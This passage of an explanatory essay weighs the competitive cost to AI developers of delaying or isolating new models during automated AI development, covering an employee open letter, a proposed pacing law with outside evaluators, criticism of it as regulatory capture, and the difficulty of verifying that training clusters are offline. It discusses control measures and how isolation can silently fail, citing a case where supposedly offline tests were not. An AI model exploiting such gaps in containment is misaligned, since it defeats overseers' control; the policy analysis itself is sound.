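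For some work, the lag hardly matters. A drug that cures a disease works just as well if a better AI exists elsewhere. In trading, war and computer security, an AI is valuable mainly for being better than its opponents, and one that lags behind them may be worth very little. Selling AI is somewhere in between. Some customers will accept an older model for privacy or a low price, but many will leave for a better one. A developer that isolates its models out of caution and loses its customers also loses the money to keep working and most of its influence over how others build AI.

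### Isolating alone or under a common rule

A developer that accepts delays for safety therefore loses ground to competitors, in addition to direct losses such as the research that OpenAI put on hold. Suppose that each company takes 180 days to build a new model with help from its previous one, and that one company waits another 90 days before letting each new model help. After three years, that company has finished four generations and its competitors have finished six. If every company waits, they all finish four and none falls behind, but the public still waits longer for whatever the later generations would have provided.

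This calculation is too simple, because a careful company could do other work during the wait and learn from its competitors' publications. It might also avoid an accident that would have delayed it by more than 90 days. But the calculation shows why developers might ask for a rule they would hesitate to adopt alone.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

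Amodei set out a plan for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require the leading laboratories to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and host evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A laboratory would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

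These measures would make isolation less of a competitive disadvantage for a company that chose it, because a team that has to wait 60 days anyway can use that time to test a model offline without falling behind. They would not by themselves require isolation, but officials with the power to block training could make it a condition of letting a risky run go ahead.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they were supposed to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is reasonable, because a company with billions of dollars can pay for evaluators and withstand a two-month wait more easily than a new competitor can. A rule that covered only the most capable models would spare most small companies, but it would still burden anyone trying to catch up with the leaders.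 The rule could still be necessary even though the leaders would benefit from it.

A national law also leaves foreign developers free to continue. If they are 12 months behind and don't slow down, a single 90-day wait shrinks the leaders' advantage by a quarter, and repeated waits could eliminate it. This is presumably why the letter calls for an international effort. Any agreement would have to define a "much stronger" model and specify who measures it.

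A rule that required isolation would be even harder to enforce. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but they can't see whether a training cluster is connected to the internet. Even an honest company could be wrong about this. Anthropic believed that its outside partner's tests were offline when they weren't. An inspector would therefore have to test the connections instead of relying on the company's word.
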